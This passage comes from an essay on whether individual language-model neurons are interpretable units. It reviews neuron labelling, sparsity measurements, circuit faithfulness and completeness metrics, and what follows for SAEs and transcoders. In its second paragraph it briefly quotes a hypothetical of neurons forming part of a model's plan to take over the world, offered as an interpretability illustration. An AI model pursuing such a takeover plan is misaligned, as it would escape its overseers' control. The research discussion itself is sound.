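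Some of Cammarata's labels do pass this kind of check. He describes a neuron that mostly fired on "pr" but also on encoded strings from web addresses. When he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words, so the label had predicted something he couldn't see in the text. It would also help to know whether one label predicts a neuron's activations as well as several would. *NeuronScope* (2026), a labelling method from January, treats the text that activates a polysemantic neuron as a mixture of concepts and writes a separate explanation for each, so it could supply the labels for that comparison.

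Naming a neuron also does not explain a model's behaviour. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The neuron's label would be accurate, but the danger would lie in the combination. Cammarata partly anticipates this, as he has come to think of neurons less as nouns than as control flow. He thinks it is better to ask what a neuron lets through than whether it has one meaning.

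Two papers from November 2026 study neurons in groups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups that support recurring behaviours. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of the group that a demonstration would report, in models from three families, and finds that more than one group can be sufficient for the same answer. In one of its studies, the results of setting neurons to zero completely conflicted with the results of replacing the same neurons' values with those from another input. An investigator could therefore label every neuron in such a group correctly and still be wrong about which ones the answer depended on.

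### An outside test of sparsity

Tigges and colleagues also argue that few neurons matter for any one token. For each token they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This matters for the labels because they describe strong activations much better than weak ones.

Later that month, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which supports the idea that larger models are sparser. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. It also rose in the three other families of ordinary, dense models, by 1.4 to 6 times.

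The same group qualifies the 92.2% figure because Tigges's team had left untouched the one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the team's rule, though 12% is enough when all the neurons are ranked together. Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from how a mixture-of-experts model sorts its tokens. In two other such models, neurons looked almost as selective when the group sorted the tokens by a standard clustering method instead. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested.

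None of this tests whether each neuron has a single function. inneratom-ai has promised a labelling study to test the 90% claim, but no independent result seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### Circuits made of neurons

The best quantitative evidence for neurons as a unit of explanation came before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Each model run gives a score m, the amount by which the model favours the correct verb form. They then calculated

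faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

"Circuit only" means that every unit outside the circuit is fixed at its average value, and "nothing" means that all units are. If the whole model scores 5, the circuit alone scores 4.8 and the model with all units fixed scores 1, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and leaves the rest intact, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

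About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures. Arora and colleagues plot the SAE scores instead of listing them, and conclude that circuits of neurons and of latents are equally sparse and faithful. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers usually used the MLP layer's output, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each unit's influence, called RelP, closed the rest of the gap. It replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold for one input.

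The agreement task only requires the circuit to preserve the preference for one verb form over another, so 200 neurons can be enough even though a model needs many thousands to predict text well. The circuit needs far more connections than neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

They also repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Tracing found 257 influential neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with transcoder latents. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name other states' capitals. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Some labels fit their groups only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds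 mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un". The diagram also leaves out the other 234 neurons. The experiment shows that neurons can reveal a similar route in another model, but not that they describe it more accurately than transcoder latents would.

### What would be left for SAEs

If Cammarata's claim held throughout a model, SAEs would lose their original justification. Neurons need no extra training, leave no error term and don't change with an SAE's random seed. The case for transcoders would weaken most, since they are designed to replace MLP neurons with something more readable. SAEs could still be useful for searching large collections of text.

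The claim is more likely to hold only in part, and it may not extend to the residual stream, where many SAEs take their input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B, all of which write into a stream of 2,304 dimensions. Their directions must therefore overlap, however clear each neuron is. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition-type compression in the residual stream, where it is needed much more, but not in the neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLP layers as already fairly tractable, but expects the residual stream to need a method that finds subspaces and attention to need one that decomposes weights.

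The claim might also hold only for strong activations. An explanation that ignored weak activations would then have a gap similar to an SAE's error term, but researchers could measure this gap directly by setting the weak activations to zero.

Even if the claim is only partly right, SAEs would have to be compared with neurons. Arora and colleagues want neurons used as a baseline for every new dictionary method. They point out that when Ameisen's team at Anthropic compared its transcoders with neurons, it selected the neurons by how active they were, not by their estimated influence on the answer. It is therefore unclear how much of the clarity of Anthropic's graphs depended on using transcoders.
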